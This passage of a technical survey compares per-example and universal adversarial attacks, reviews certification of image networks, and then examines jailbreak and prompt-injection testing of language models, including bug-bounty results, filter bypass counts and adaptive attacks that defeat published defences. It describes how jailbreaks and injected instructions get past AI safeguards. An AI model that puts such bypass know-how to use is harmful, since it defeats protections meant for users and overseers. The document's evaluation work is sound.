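The per-example attack caused 1.4 to 13 times as many errors as the best universal one across the codes, networks and noise levels, excluding one doubtful entry. The ratio was usually largest when the channel was clean. Choi and Farnia's principal-component method did more harm than the gradient search in all 24 combinations, as it had on images.

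The absolute error rates may be unreliable. Lei and colleagues limit the length of each change to a thousandth of the signal's length. At this noise level, the channel's own noise is about 45% as long as the signal, so a random change of the stated size would add about 0.0005% to the noise power. Yet the attacks raise the error rate fivefold. A 26% increase in noise power raises errors about 33-fold, so a fivefold rise would take roughly 10% more noise power. The attacks may have used a larger limit than the paper states. If they all used the same limit, the comparison between attackers still holds.

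### How to measure each risk by attack

If an attack stays within the rules, the risk is at least as high as the damage it does, apart from sampling error. A failed attack does not show that the risk is low, so testing with attacks gives only a lower bound on the risk. An upper bound requires a proof about the model. Testing against each of the two attackers requires a different use of the data.

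| Step | Per-example attacker | Committed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a change using | each test input and its label | a separate fitting sample |
| Combine several attacks by | counting an input as an error if any attack succeeds on it | choosing the most harmful one on a validation sample |
| Report the error rate on | the same test inputs | fresh inputs |

The per-example test can use the same inputs for the attack and the scoring, because the real attacker also sees each input first. In the committed test, reusing inputs would give the attacker knowledge it doesn't have. Counting every input that the model gets wrong under at least one of several universal perturbations has the same problem, because it lets the attacker pick a perturbation for each input and so measures a per-example risk.

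Suppose a committed attacker can choose from 1,000 perturbations, each of which causes errors on 10% of all inputs, independently of the others. The committed risk, R_com, is then 10%. An evaluator tries all 1,000 on the same 50 images and reports the error rate of the most harmful one. A typical perturbation causes five errors, but there is a 63% chance that at least one causes 13 or more, in which case the evaluator reports a committed risk of at least 26%. On fresh images, the same perturbation would cause errors on about 10%.

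A fresh sample also makes the margin of error easy to calculate. If a perturbation causes errors on 30% of 1,000 inputs that weren't used to choose it, Hoeffding's inequality implies, with 95% confidence, that R_com is at least 26%. Lei and colleagues prove a bound of this type, which applies only to a perturbation chosen before the sample is drawn. An evaluator who reuses the 50 fitting images needs a margin that holds for all 1,000 candidates at once. That margin is 31 percentage points, which is larger than the 26% error rate observed on those images, so the result gives no useful lower bound on R_com.

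With an exact search, the error rate would on average be at least R_com on the fitting sample and at most R_com on fresh inputs. With a gradient search, the rate on the fitting sample can be above or below R_com, so only the rate on fresh inputs is still a bound on average.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues, in *Stochastic Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Fixed Optimization Constraint and Ensured High-probability Transferability*, study the difference between these two rates, measured as average loss. They prove that the expected size of this difference is at most a constant times the average change in the perturbation when one image in the fitting sample is replaced. A perturbation that depends heavily on single images will therefore do less harm on other images than on the fitting sample. The difference can be larger if the attacker fits the perturbation to a substitute model, depending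 on how far the substitute's weights are from the target's.

Jin and colleagues also identify a programming choice that weakens the attack. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so many implementations trim v to fit each image and carry the trimmed version forward to the next. A white pixel in one image then prevents v from brightening that position, and a black pixel in another prevents v from darkening it. Jin and colleagues prove that if such a search converges, v must keep every image in the fitting sample within the pixel range, which can leave only v = 0. They propose limiting v to a fixed range, averaged over the images. A simpler remedy is to leave v untrimmed and trim only the finished image x + v.

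### Attacks that pass through the physical world

For a physical attack, the test should also alter the perturbation itself. Xu and Singh (2022), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that weather changes the contrast of a sticker on a camera and that noise alters a sound played through the air. In their experiments, an ordinary universal perturbation often stopped working after changes such as rotation or a shift in brightness. A purely digital test can therefore overstate the risk from an attacker who uses ordinary perturbations. But when the attacker optimised the perturbation over random versions of these changes, it became up to 23% more robust than the baselines. For this attacker the committed risk has a second average, over the physical changes τ:

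sup over v of E_τ[ E[ loss(h(x + τ(v)), y) ] ]

To estimate how often a given perturbation keeps working after such changes, Xu and Singh draw 738 random changes, enough to put the estimate within 5 percentage points of the true rate with 95% confidence. This guarantee covers the random choice of τ on a fixed set of images. New images still need a separate test, and the paper uses 2,000 images for fitting and 1,000 for scoring.

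### Replaying old perturbations

Storing the perturbations that fooled one model and trying them on the next takes little work. Each perturbation is an allowed attack, so the errors it causes give a lower bound, but the bound can be far too low because nobody fitted the attack to the new model. The result estimates neither R_point nor R_com, and the same applies to fixed sets of attack prompts.

In the decoder experiments on another code, PGD attacks made for ECCT caused errors on 1.8% of CrossMPT's messages, while attacks made for CrossMPT caused errors on 3.3%. Lei and colleagues also replayed the attacks made for ECCT on two traditional decoders, whose error rates hardly changed. They describe these decoders as robust, but the experiment shows only that the decoders resist attacks designed for a different program. An attacker who targets them directly might cause many more errors.

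Replaying can also reverse a comparison. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, a classifier trained against a map kept an accuracy of 74% on images altered by that map, while eight other classifiers fell to between 42% and 57% on the same images. Ranking the nine by these figures would favour the one trained against the attack, regardless of how they would rank under attacks fitted to each model.

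### Signs that a test has gone wrong

Several results should make an evaluator suspect the attack, the code or the table before drawing conclusions about the model:

- A universal attack beats the per-example attack on the same inputs and with the same limit. The per-example search has then failed. Adding v to its starting points, and keeping the best result, fixes this. In one entry of the decoder results, a universal attack causes errors on 6.3% of messages and the one-step per-example attack on 1.1%. The same universal attack caused only 1.0% on a noisier channel, where it should do more harm. The entry is probably a misprint, since a value ten times lower would fit both comparisons.
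- Robustness jumps up and down as a setting changes smoothly. Mummadi and colleagues trained three CIFAR-10 networks per-example with limits of 18, 22 and 26 and the same σ. The smallest harmful universal perturbations they found had sizes of 55.8, 93.3 and 63.8. It seems more likely that the search missed a smaller perturbation for the middle network than that this network is so much stronger than its neighbours.
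- Very large limits do not produce the error rates they must. If the attacker may replace any image with any other, the per-example error rate should be 100% for a classifier that uses more than one label. A committed attacker can at least turn every image into the same one, which causes 90% errors with ten equally common classes.
- Accuracy falls sharply when a different kind of attack replaces PGD. The network may have made its gradients uninformative without becoming robust. The classifier trained against an unrestricted map lost 6 points between PGD and AutoAttack, and the one trained against the restricted map lost 0.4. A small difference makes this failure less likely but does not prove that the robustness is real, although *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* treats it as proof.
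- A universal perturbation does less harm to fresh inputs as the fitting sample grows. More data should help the attacker, so the search may be trimming v to suit every image.
- The defence includes a component that the attack ignored. Mummadi and colleagues make this objection to defences that detect universal perturbations or remove them before classification, because their designers assumed an attacker who does not know about the extra component. A fair test fits the attack to the whole system.

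## Certifying a model against each attacker

A certificate is a proof that no allowed attack can push a given model's error above a stated value. A failed attack doesn't prove this, because a better one might succeed. Verification software produces certificates by bounding the network's outputs over all allowed changes at once. It can treat each input separately against a per-example attacker, but it has to consider several inputs together to get a tight bound against a universal perturbation.

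### Proving that one input is safe

The simplest method is interval bound propagation (IBP). If each pixel may change by at most ε, its possible values form an interval. The software uses these intervals to calculate a range for every unit in the first layer, then the next, and so on up to the output scores. If the lowest possible score of the true class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no allowed change can alter the answer.

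IBP ranges are often too wide because the method ignores how units depend on each other. If one unit computes p and another computes −p, with p between −1 and 1, their sum is always 0, but IBP gives it a range from −2 to 2.

Linear bounds retain more of this dependence. Let m_j(v) be the margin over a wrong class j, meaning the true class's score minus the score of j after the attacker adds v to the input. The software finds a vector a_j and a number b_j such that, whenever no entry of v exceeds ε in size,

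m_j(v) ≥ a_j·v + b_j

The lowest value of the right-hand side is b_j − ε‖a_j‖₁, where ‖a_j‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of a_j. If this value is positive for every wrong class, the input is safe. The approximation comes from the ReLU function, max(p, 0). The line αp is never above this function when the slope α is between 0 and 1. Every such slope therefore gives a valid bound, and the software can search for a good slope.

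Per-example certified accuracy is the share of a set of inputs that the software proves safe. R_point on that set is at most 1 minus this share. It may be much lower, since an input without a proof may still be safe.

### Why one change may not fool two inputs

A per-example certificate is also valid against universal perturbations of the same size, but it can be very loose because the proof for each input allows for that input's own worst perturbation.

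In the medical scan example, with the cut-off at 50, suppose the attacker can add the same number v, between −10 and 10, to the brightness of every scan. Scan A (spot at 55, abnormal) has margin 5 + v, and scan B (spot at 45, normal) has margin 5 − v. Each margin can fall to −5, so a per-example verifier certifies neither scan. But A is misclassified only if v is below −5, and B only if v is 5 or more. No single v causes both errors, so accuracy on this pair is at least 50%.

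To prove this, a verifier uses the same v for both scans and solves a linear program:

minimise t, subject to 5 + v ≤ t, 5 − v ≤ t and −10 ≤ v ≤ 10

The linear program minimizes the larger of the two margins. The minimum is 5, at v = 0, which is positive, so at least one scan is always classified correctly. A shorter proof uses the average of the two margins, which is 5 for every v. Two negative numbers can't have a positive average. In general, the verifier searches for weights that keep the weighted average of the margins positive for every v, which is the dual form of the linear program.

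With more inputs, we want to know how many of them a single change can fool. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, gave the first method for this. It calculates linear bounds a_ij·v + b_ij for each input i and wrong class j, then solves

minimise (z_1 + … + z_k)/k over all v with no entry larger than ε in size,

where z_i is 1 if a_ij·v + b_ij is positive for every wrong class j, and 0 otherwise. This is a mixed-integer program, because v can vary continuously while each z_i is either 0 or 1. Its solution is a lower bound on the accuracy over the k inputs under any universal perturbation of the allowed size.

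Scan C (spot at 42, normal) has a margin of 8 − v. A change of v = 10 fools B and C, and no single change fools all three scans, so the program returns an accuracy of 1/3. The committed risk is therefore at most 2/3, and in this example it is exactly 2/3. Per-example certification returns an accuracy of 0.

An exact program for a whole network would need up to one integer variable per ReLU unit per input. Zeng and colleagues calculate linear bounds first, which makes the number of integer variables proportional to the number of inputs times the number of classes, whatever the size of the network. On a small network with ordinary training for MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), linking 100 inputs in this way raised certified accuracy from 52% to 63% against changes of up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

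### Choosing the bounds jointly

The 2023 method links inputs only through the shared v, and the software sets the slopes α separately for each input. Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, choose the slopes for several inputs together.

For example, suppose a network has the margin max(v + 5, 0) − 2 on scan A and 5 − v on scan B, with v again between −10 and 10. A fails when v is below −3 and B fails when v is 5 or more, so no single change fools both. The lower bound for A is α(v + 5) − 2. The best slope for A alone is α = 0, which gives a bound of −2 everywhere, because any larger slope gives a lower value at v = −10. But with that bound, the verifier can't rule out that both scans fail at v = 10. With α = 1, the bound is v + 3, which is worse for A alone because it falls to −7, but is positive wherever B fails. The linear program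 then gives t = 4, which proves that no single change fools both scans.

Banerjee and Singh's software, RACoon, adjusts the slopes and the weights on the inputs together, using gradient steps. Any values it reaches give a valid proof, even if better ones exist. RACoon doesn't refine the bounds for every subset of inputs, because k inputs have 2^k − 1 non-empty subsets. It sets aside the inputs that it can prove safe individually, takes up to about ten of the remaining inputs that came closest to a proof, and refines the bounds for small groups of these. The mixed-integer program then uses all the bounds.

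The table gives some of the 2024 results. Each figure is an average over ten random samples. Each sample has 20 images for MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-10. The three methods other than "ordinary" use verification bounds during training. The last column gives RACoon's running time per sample.

| Data and network | Training | Largest change (0–255) | Per-example certificate | Shared v only | RACoon | Seconds |
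|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvSmall | ordinary | 20 | 38.5% | 48.0% | 54.0% | 5.2 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | COLT | 38 | 69.0% | 69.0% | 85.5% | 2.7 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | DiffAI | 51 | 81.5% | 81.5% | 91.5% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | ordinary | 1 | 52.0% | 55.0% | 58.0% | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-10, IBPSmall | IBP | 6 | 17.0% | 17.0% | 39.0% | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | DiffAI | 3 | 17.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% | 11.9 |

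The per-example and RACoon columns are both lower bounds on accuracy, so the difference between them does not measure the difference between R_point and R_com. The per-example verifier used fixed slopes, and better slopes might have raised its figures too. Banerjee and Singh tested the components separately and found that joint refinement with the mixed-integer program gave the tightest bounds.

In some applications, the k inputs together make up one task. For example, a faulty scanner may distort every digit of a number in the same way, and the aim is to bound how many digits the network can misread. For strings of 20 binary digits and pixel changes of up to 77 on the 0–255 scale, per-example bounds on one network gave an average upper limit of 12 misread digits. RACoon lowered this limit to 3.

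### When a certificate is low

Zeng and colleagues also ran three universal attacks on the networks they certified. For a network with per-example adversarial training and changes of up to 16, they could certify an accuracy of only 31%, but the strongest attack left the accuracy at 98.8%. The worst-case accuracy could be anywhere between these figures. For a network trained with IBP, the certificate was 96% and the accuracy under attack 98.6%, so there the true value is known almost exactly. (The paper labels these as CIFAR-10 networks, but it certifies 0% for the same architecture on CIFAR-10 at a change of only 3. The data were more likely MNIST.)

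Judged by certificates alone, the IBP network looks three times as robust as the other one, but much of the difference may come from how easy its outputs are to bound. A network's size also affects how easy it is to bound. The largest of the ordinarily trained MNIST networks had a certified accuracy of 0% at a change of 8, which may be due more to loose bounds than to weakness. Neither verifier scales to ImageNet networks.

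A certificate also holds no matter how the attacker found v, so it covers any backdoor trigger within the certified size. A backdoor trigger is a pattern that an attacker plants in the training data to fool the network later. When Zeng and colleagues planted a faint trigger of size 5 in a digit network, certified accuracy dropped sharply before the allowed change reached 5. A trigger that turns black pixels white has a size of 255, and no useful certificate exists at that size.

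### Training for a certificate

Certified training replaces adversarial training's search for attacks with a calculated upper bound on the worst loss. When interval bound propagation (IBP) covers every allowed change, its ranges are so wide that training the model to narrow them greatly lowers its clean accuracy. SABR therefore finds one harmful change for each image and calculates IBP bounds only in a small box around it.

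Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, adapted this idea to the committed attacker. A universal perturbation that fools only one image does little damage, and one that fools several must be a harmful change for each of them. Their method, CITRUS, therefore finds a harmful change for each image in a batch of five, then trains each image on small boxes around the changes found for the other four. The boxes cover only a small part of the allowed changes, so the training loss is not a certificate. Xu and Singh therefore ran RACoon on the trained networks, using groups of five test images.

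| Data, largest change (0–255) | Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 | SABR | 79.2% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | TAPS | 79.8% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | CITRUS | 83.5% | 67.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | SABR | 52.4% | 41.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | TAPS | 52.8% | 40.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | CITRUS | 63.1% | 39.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 | SABR | 28.9% | 21.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 | TAPS | 29.0% | 24.7% |
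| TinyImageNet, 1 | CITRUS | 35.6% | 26.3% |

SABR and TAPS train against the per-example attacker. Compared with them, CITRUS mainly improves clean accuracy, by about 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at a change of 8, though its certified accuracy there is slightly lower. When Xu and Singh added each image's own harmful change back into training, clean accuracy fell from 63.1% to 50.2%, and certified accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. So most of the accuracy lost in per-example training comes from protection that isn't needed against a committed attacker.

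In the same setting, universal adversarial training had a much higher clean accuracy of 94.3% but a certified accuracy of only 0.9%. Like the low certificates above, the 0.9% figure may reflect loose bounds rather than successful attacks.

Xu and Singh report no per-example certified accuracy for these networks, and they warn that CITRUS could give a false sense of security where per-example attacks are feasible. CITRUS is also slow to train and certify. Training on CIFAR-10 at a change of 8 took about 20 hours on one graphics card, compared with 4 hours for SABR, and certifying the whole test set took about 11 hours.

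### From k inputs to the whole distribution

A proof about k inputs does not by itself cover future inputs. Zeng and colleagues show that if the model is fixed before the sample is drawn, the proof can be extended with a bound for a single perturbation v*, the one that does the most harm on the whole distribution. Unlike the learning guarantees, this extension does not require uniform convergence, even though the attacker can choose among infinitely many perturbations.

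1. v* depends on the model and the distribution, but not on the sample. The share of sampled inputs that the linear bounds certify under v* is therefore an ordinary average, and with probability at least 1 − δ it exceeds its expected value by at most some margin s.
2. The certificate is a minimum over all perturbations, so it is at most the certified share under v*.
3. An input that the bounds certify under v* is classified correctly under v*. The true accuracy under v* is therefore at least the expected certified share.

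These steps show that the worst-case accuracy on the distribution is at least the certificate minus s. By Hoeffding's inequality, s = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) for n independent inputs. Zeng and colleagues use Bennett's inequality, which gives a slightly larger margin here. With 1,000 inputs, they certify with 90% confidence that an ordinarily trained MNIST network is at least 84.7% accurate under changes of up to 6. Their margin is about 3.5 points, so the certificate on the sample must have been about 88%.

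The argument works without uniform convergence because the minimum over the sample errs toward making the model look worse than it is. An attack that overfits to the sample would make an estimate of R_com too high, but an upper bound would still hold. The bound can be very loose, as in the earlier example, where some transformation fools every input in any given sample although R_com is 0.

Certifying in small groups also makes the bound looser. With groups of five, the certificate bounds the shared-perturbation risk R_5, which can be well above R_com, so even a perfect verifier could greatly understate the committed attacker's disadvantage. This may explain why the MNIST network above had an average certificate of only 79% on samples of 100 images.

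Xu and Singh prove that the average certificate over groups is a valid lower bound for one perturbation applied to the entire test set. The three steps above extend this bound to the distribution, with n as the total number of images. This extension and the following figures are original calculations. For CITRUS on CIFAR-10 at a change of 8, the 10,000 test images give a margin of 1.2 points at 95% confidence, so the worst-case accuracy is at least 38.6%, provided nobody used the test images to choose the model or its settings. RACoon's 39% for the IBPSmall network comes from only 100 images, so its margin is 12.2 points and the guarantee is 26.8%.

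### What to check in a reported certificate

- **Which attacker.** A universal certificate gives little assurance against per-example attacks. It also doesn't cover Choi and Farnia's universal directions, where the attacker adjusts the strength for each input.
- **How many inputs share a perturbation, and how many there are in total.** The first number affects how loose the certificate is, and the second determines the statistical margin. Certificates for groups of 5 and groups of 20 are not directly comparable.
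- **Which norm, size and scale.** A change of 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1 is 25.5 on a scale of 0 to 255. A small limit on every pixel excludes patches.
- **What happens at the edge of the pixel range.** The mixed-integer program assumes that every input becomes exactly x + v. If the deployed software then clips pixels to the valid range, the effective change differs between images, and a universal certificate applies only if the verifier treated clipping as part of the network. A per-example certificate is safe here, because clipping a valid image's altered version never makes the change larger.
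- **Sample or population.** A claim about future inputs needs a confidence level and a sample that played no part in choosing the model. If a developer certifies ten models on one sample and reports the best, the margin has to hold for all ten. With 1,000 inputs and 95% confidence, this raises it from 3.9 to 5.1 points.

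## Attack prompts for language models

The verifiers for small image networks do not scale to large language models, so developers rely on tests in which people and programs try to break the models. Many of these tests use jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model gives help it should refuse. The best-known tests measure whether one jailbreak works on many requests, although a real attacker can write a new one for each request.

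Both definitions of risk also apply to language models. The input x is a harmful request, h is the whole system, including any filters around the model, and the loss is 1 if the system gives a harmful answer with enough detail to count. A universal attack prompt is a fixed text that the attacker combines with every request, so it is a transformation T. R_com is the share of requests that the system answers when the attacker uses the most effective universal prompt. R_point is the share that it answers when the attacker writes a separate prompt for each request. D covers only harmful requests, so a risk of 10% means that the system answers one harmful request in ten.

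A jailbreaker always knows the request and can reword it after a refusal, unlike someone who puts a sticker on a lens and cannot know the future frames. This makes the jailbreaker the per-example attacker in the earlier table of attacker knowledge. A jailbreaker who commits to one prompt does so because it takes less effort. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or e-mail that an AI system will read while working for somebody else. That attacker often has to write the text before knowing what the user will ask, so R_com is the closer fit.

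### When an attack prompt is a linear transformation

Montasser and colleagues state that attack prompts "can be represented with linear transformations". With a small correction, this is true for fixed strings, but it does not follow that their linear bound applies. If it did, such attacks would not increase the VC dimension.

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a vector called an embedding. The input can be treated as a row of slots that hold one embedding each, with zeros in the unused slots. Putting a fixed string before a request shifts every embedding by the same number of slots, which is a linear map A, and fills the freed slots with fixed vectors, which adds a constant c. The input x becomes Ax + c, the same form as an image with a patch on it. A string placed after the request is harder to describe, because its position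 depends on the request's length.

Both cases become exactly linear if each slot holds one more number f, which is 1 in a used slot and 0 in an empty one. To append a token with embedding s, the map leaves the first slot alone and fills every later slot i with

x_i + (f_{i−1} − f_i)·s

The bracket is 1 in the first empty slot and 0 everywhere else, so s lands directly after the request. Longer strings work in the same way. (This derivation is original.)

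The linear bound still fails because a language model, like an image transformer, uses the same weights in every slot. The bound for finite families works, however. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000^20 strings of 20 tokens, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is about 332. Up to constants, such strings therefore add at most about 332 to d, which is negligible for a network with billions of parameters.

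Paraphrasing is not linear in this sense. A linear map adds up separate contributions from each token, but the right paraphrase of "bank" depends on whether the sentence is about money or rivers. A fixed rewriting program is a single map T, so R_com is still defined, and the finite bound covers any list of such programs.

Attacks over several turns depart further from this setting. Each message can depend on the model's last reply, so the model's input depends on the model h as well as the request x, and no map from requests to inputs describes the attack. We can still call an attacker committed if it fixes in advance a rule for choosing each message from the conversation so far. But the system's error is then no longer the error of h∘T, and the bounds on vc(H∘𝒯) do not carry over.

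### What counts as a universal jailbreak

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach, possibly automated, that reliably gets detailed harmful information on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain". Because the approach can be automated, a program that searches for new wording for every request counts as one approach, just as software that computes fresh noise for every picture counts as one map. With a good enough search, the program's success rate approaches R_point. A definition that requires one fixed prompt avoids this ambiguity.

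Sharma and colleagues tested filters that screen the inputs and outputs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 per report. About 183 of those invited were active, and they spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). A grading model compared each answer with a checklist of facts taken from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer counted if it scored at least half that model's average.

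None of the 113 reports got answers to all ten questions, though nine got answers to more than six. For each question, at least four reports got an answer, and for the easiest, more than 30 did, so an attacker who could choose a report for each question would have had all ten answers. On these ten questions, at this threshold, the committed risk was therefore at least 70% and the per-example risk was 100%. When answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, the best report got five, and the best participant got six by pooling several reports.

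These figures probably overstate the harm, because participants exploited the grading. Some reworded a question until it was innocuous, and others obtained very long answers that matched the checklist simply because they were long. Rewording a question until it is innocuous breaks the assumption that its true label stays the same, since the system may be right to answer the new question. Sharma and colleagues also excluded one report that had seemed to answer every question, because a deployment error had let through up to 128 tokens after the filter raised an alarm. Excluding it is fair in a claim about the filter, but a claim about the deployed system should count it.

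The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes successors that refuse far less, down to 0.05% for the production version. The tests use eight questions, and a jailbreak counts as high-risk if it answers more than five of them at half detail.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight |
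|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Filter that reads each answer together with its request | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | none in the bounty programme |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | none in 1,736 hours |

There were too few high-risk jailbreaks to rank the systems with confidence. If the first and last systems had the same true rate per attempt, there would still be about a 15% chance that the production version accounted for at most one of their 14 high-risk jailbreaks. That calculation treats attempts as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The questions and the guarded models also changed between tests. The count of zero for the two-stage filter covers only the bounty programme. Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the programme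 found universal jailbreaks for the filter, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Definitions of a universal jailbreak vary, even within a paper. Cunningham and colleagues define it as one that works on a majority of the target questions, but their headline result is about jailbreaks that work on all eight. Under the majority definition, the one high-risk jailbreak of the production version would arguably count as universal. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic asks for a jailbreak that works "across many topics" but doesn't specify how many.

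OpenAI's rules are more explicit. Its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) set separate prizes for the two kinds of attack: $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten safety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation, and $10,000 for the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (April 2026) required one prompt for five questions and replaced the prize for several prompts with smaller discretionary awards. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, added GPT-5.6 and raised the reward to $50,000. Participants sign non-disclosure agreements, so outsiders cannot treat the absence of published jailbreaks as evidence that nobody found any.

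The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures how much effort a jailbreak takes as well as whether it succeeds. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, but that for certain kinds of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* describes such an improvement as going from 10 minutes to 7 hours. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute also reported a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn tasks where the model acts as an agent. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

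The number of hours an expert needs to break a safeguard helps a developer judge how much protection it provides. But this number doesn't measure risk under either definition, and it can drop suddenly when somebody automates the search for attacks.

### When nobody finds a universal jailbreak

A system can pass a test easily if a jailbreak counts only when it works on every question. Suppose a prompt works on 80% of harmful requests. The chance that it works on all of ten randomly chosen requests is only 0.8^10, or 11%, and the chance for five requests is 33%. If a search finds only this prompt, the result of a ten-question test would usually be "no universal jailbreak", even though R_com is at least 80%. The largest share of questions that any one prompt worked on is much more informative than whether a prompt worked on all of them.

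Even that share is only a lower bound for those questions, and the participants knew the questions while they wrote their prompts. To support a claim that a prompt is universal, researchers need to test it on requests its writer had not seen, as with any attack committed in advance.

The absence of a universal jailbreak also does not limit the harm from a new prompt for each request. The earlier bound multiplies R_com by the number of transformations, which has 101 digits for 20-token strings. We would therefore learn nothing about R_point from a proof that no string works on more than 1% of requests.

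Testing against the per-request attacker requires a new search for every request. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) does this for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, applying four families of automated attack to 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The tests included hundreds of thousands of attempts, and every apparent success received an independent second check. As in the image tests, the estimate of R_point is the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded, which can be far higher than the share of attempts that succeeded.

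### Why one prompt might matter more, and why one answer might be enough

Sharma and colleagues justify the committed standard by the kind of misuse they fear most, in which someone without training carries out a long technical process. That person needs reliable help with most of the steps and cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one. In the researchers' simple model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a process has ten steps that are independent and all necessary, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

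This argument holds only if the attacker cannot recognise success. If the attacker can make five independent attempts at each step and knows enough to pick out a good answer, the chance of completing all ten steps rises to 90%. The committed standard therefore suits a novice who copies a recipe but is a rather poor fit for a competent chemist or programmer.

Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that disguise requests and answers on a set of difficult science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and 49% with the other. A novice would struggle to notice the additional errors. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find one that reduces accuracy less.

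Universal prompts are also worrying because they can be reused. Thousands of people who could not have found such a prompt themselves can use one that took 100 hours to find. If each request needs a new search, every attacker has to spend time searching. Automation weakens this argument, since a program can run the searches with little effort from the attacker. Reuse also helps the defender, who can study a widely shared prompt and block it. Prompts written for single requests may have no more in common than the malware files with different edits.

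The main objection to the committed standard is that one answer can do serious damage. This objection was at issue in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and a related model, and Anthropic had to cut off all customers to comply (The Decoder, *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, and that a narrow one should not be grounds for recalling a model. It also conceded that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks.

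According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the case involved a report by Amazon researchers, who got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to demonstrate how to exploit one. Every model that Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June. This account comes from Anthropic, whose product was at stake, and the company says the original directive gave no details of the government's concern.

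Anthropic's argument about weaker models is better than its argument about narrowness, because it concerns what the attacker gained. Narrowness alone would not have made the bypass harmless. If only one request matters, R_com and R_point are equal, since a prompt that works for that request works for every request under consideration. The severity of the answer then matters, but neither formula measures it when the loss is either 0 or 1.

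A draft severity scale that Anthropic published in July reflects this. It adds up scores for how much the attacker gains, how many tasks the jailbreak works on (its breadth), how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can discover it. A jailbreak that works on a single vulnerability scores 0 for breadth. But assessors may raise the final rating for one severe output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

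### Fixed prompts and attackers who adapt

Adapting to a request is different from adapting to a defence. An attacker can spend months developing a universal prompt to get past one filter, and a prompt written for a single request can be years older than the system it is tried on.

| | One prompt for all requests | A new prompt for each request |
|---|---|---|
| Written before the defence existed | Replay of old universal prompts | Replay of old request-specific prompts |
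| Fitted to the defence | Estimates R_com | Estimates R_point |

The replays in the top row, like stored image perturbations, estimate neither risk, but much of the published evidence for defences comes from them.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. When they adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate was above 90% for most of them. Two defences that mark or repeat the trusted instructions let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. For MetaSecAlign, which trains a model on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, a separate detector, did better, letting through 71% of the adaptive attacks.

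Nasr and colleagues compare the training result with results for image networks, where only training that searches for new attacks as the model changes has made models meaningfully robust.

Nasr and colleagues' automated attacks were too weak in places. The automated search succeeded on 69% of a selected subset of cases, while the participants in a human competition collectively succeeded on all of them. Even an automated adaptive test may therefore understate the risk considerably. Nasr and colleagues also checked successes by hand, because grading models can be manipulated in the same ways as the systems they grade.

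*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also reports that, on a small open model, the defences PIGuard, MetaSecAlign and MELON rarely failed against fixed injections but failed up to 50% of the time against attackers who revised their text after watching the defended system respond. Nasr and colleagues reached 96% against MetaSecAlign, but the attackers and test conditions were different, so the lower figure is not evidence that the defence has improved.

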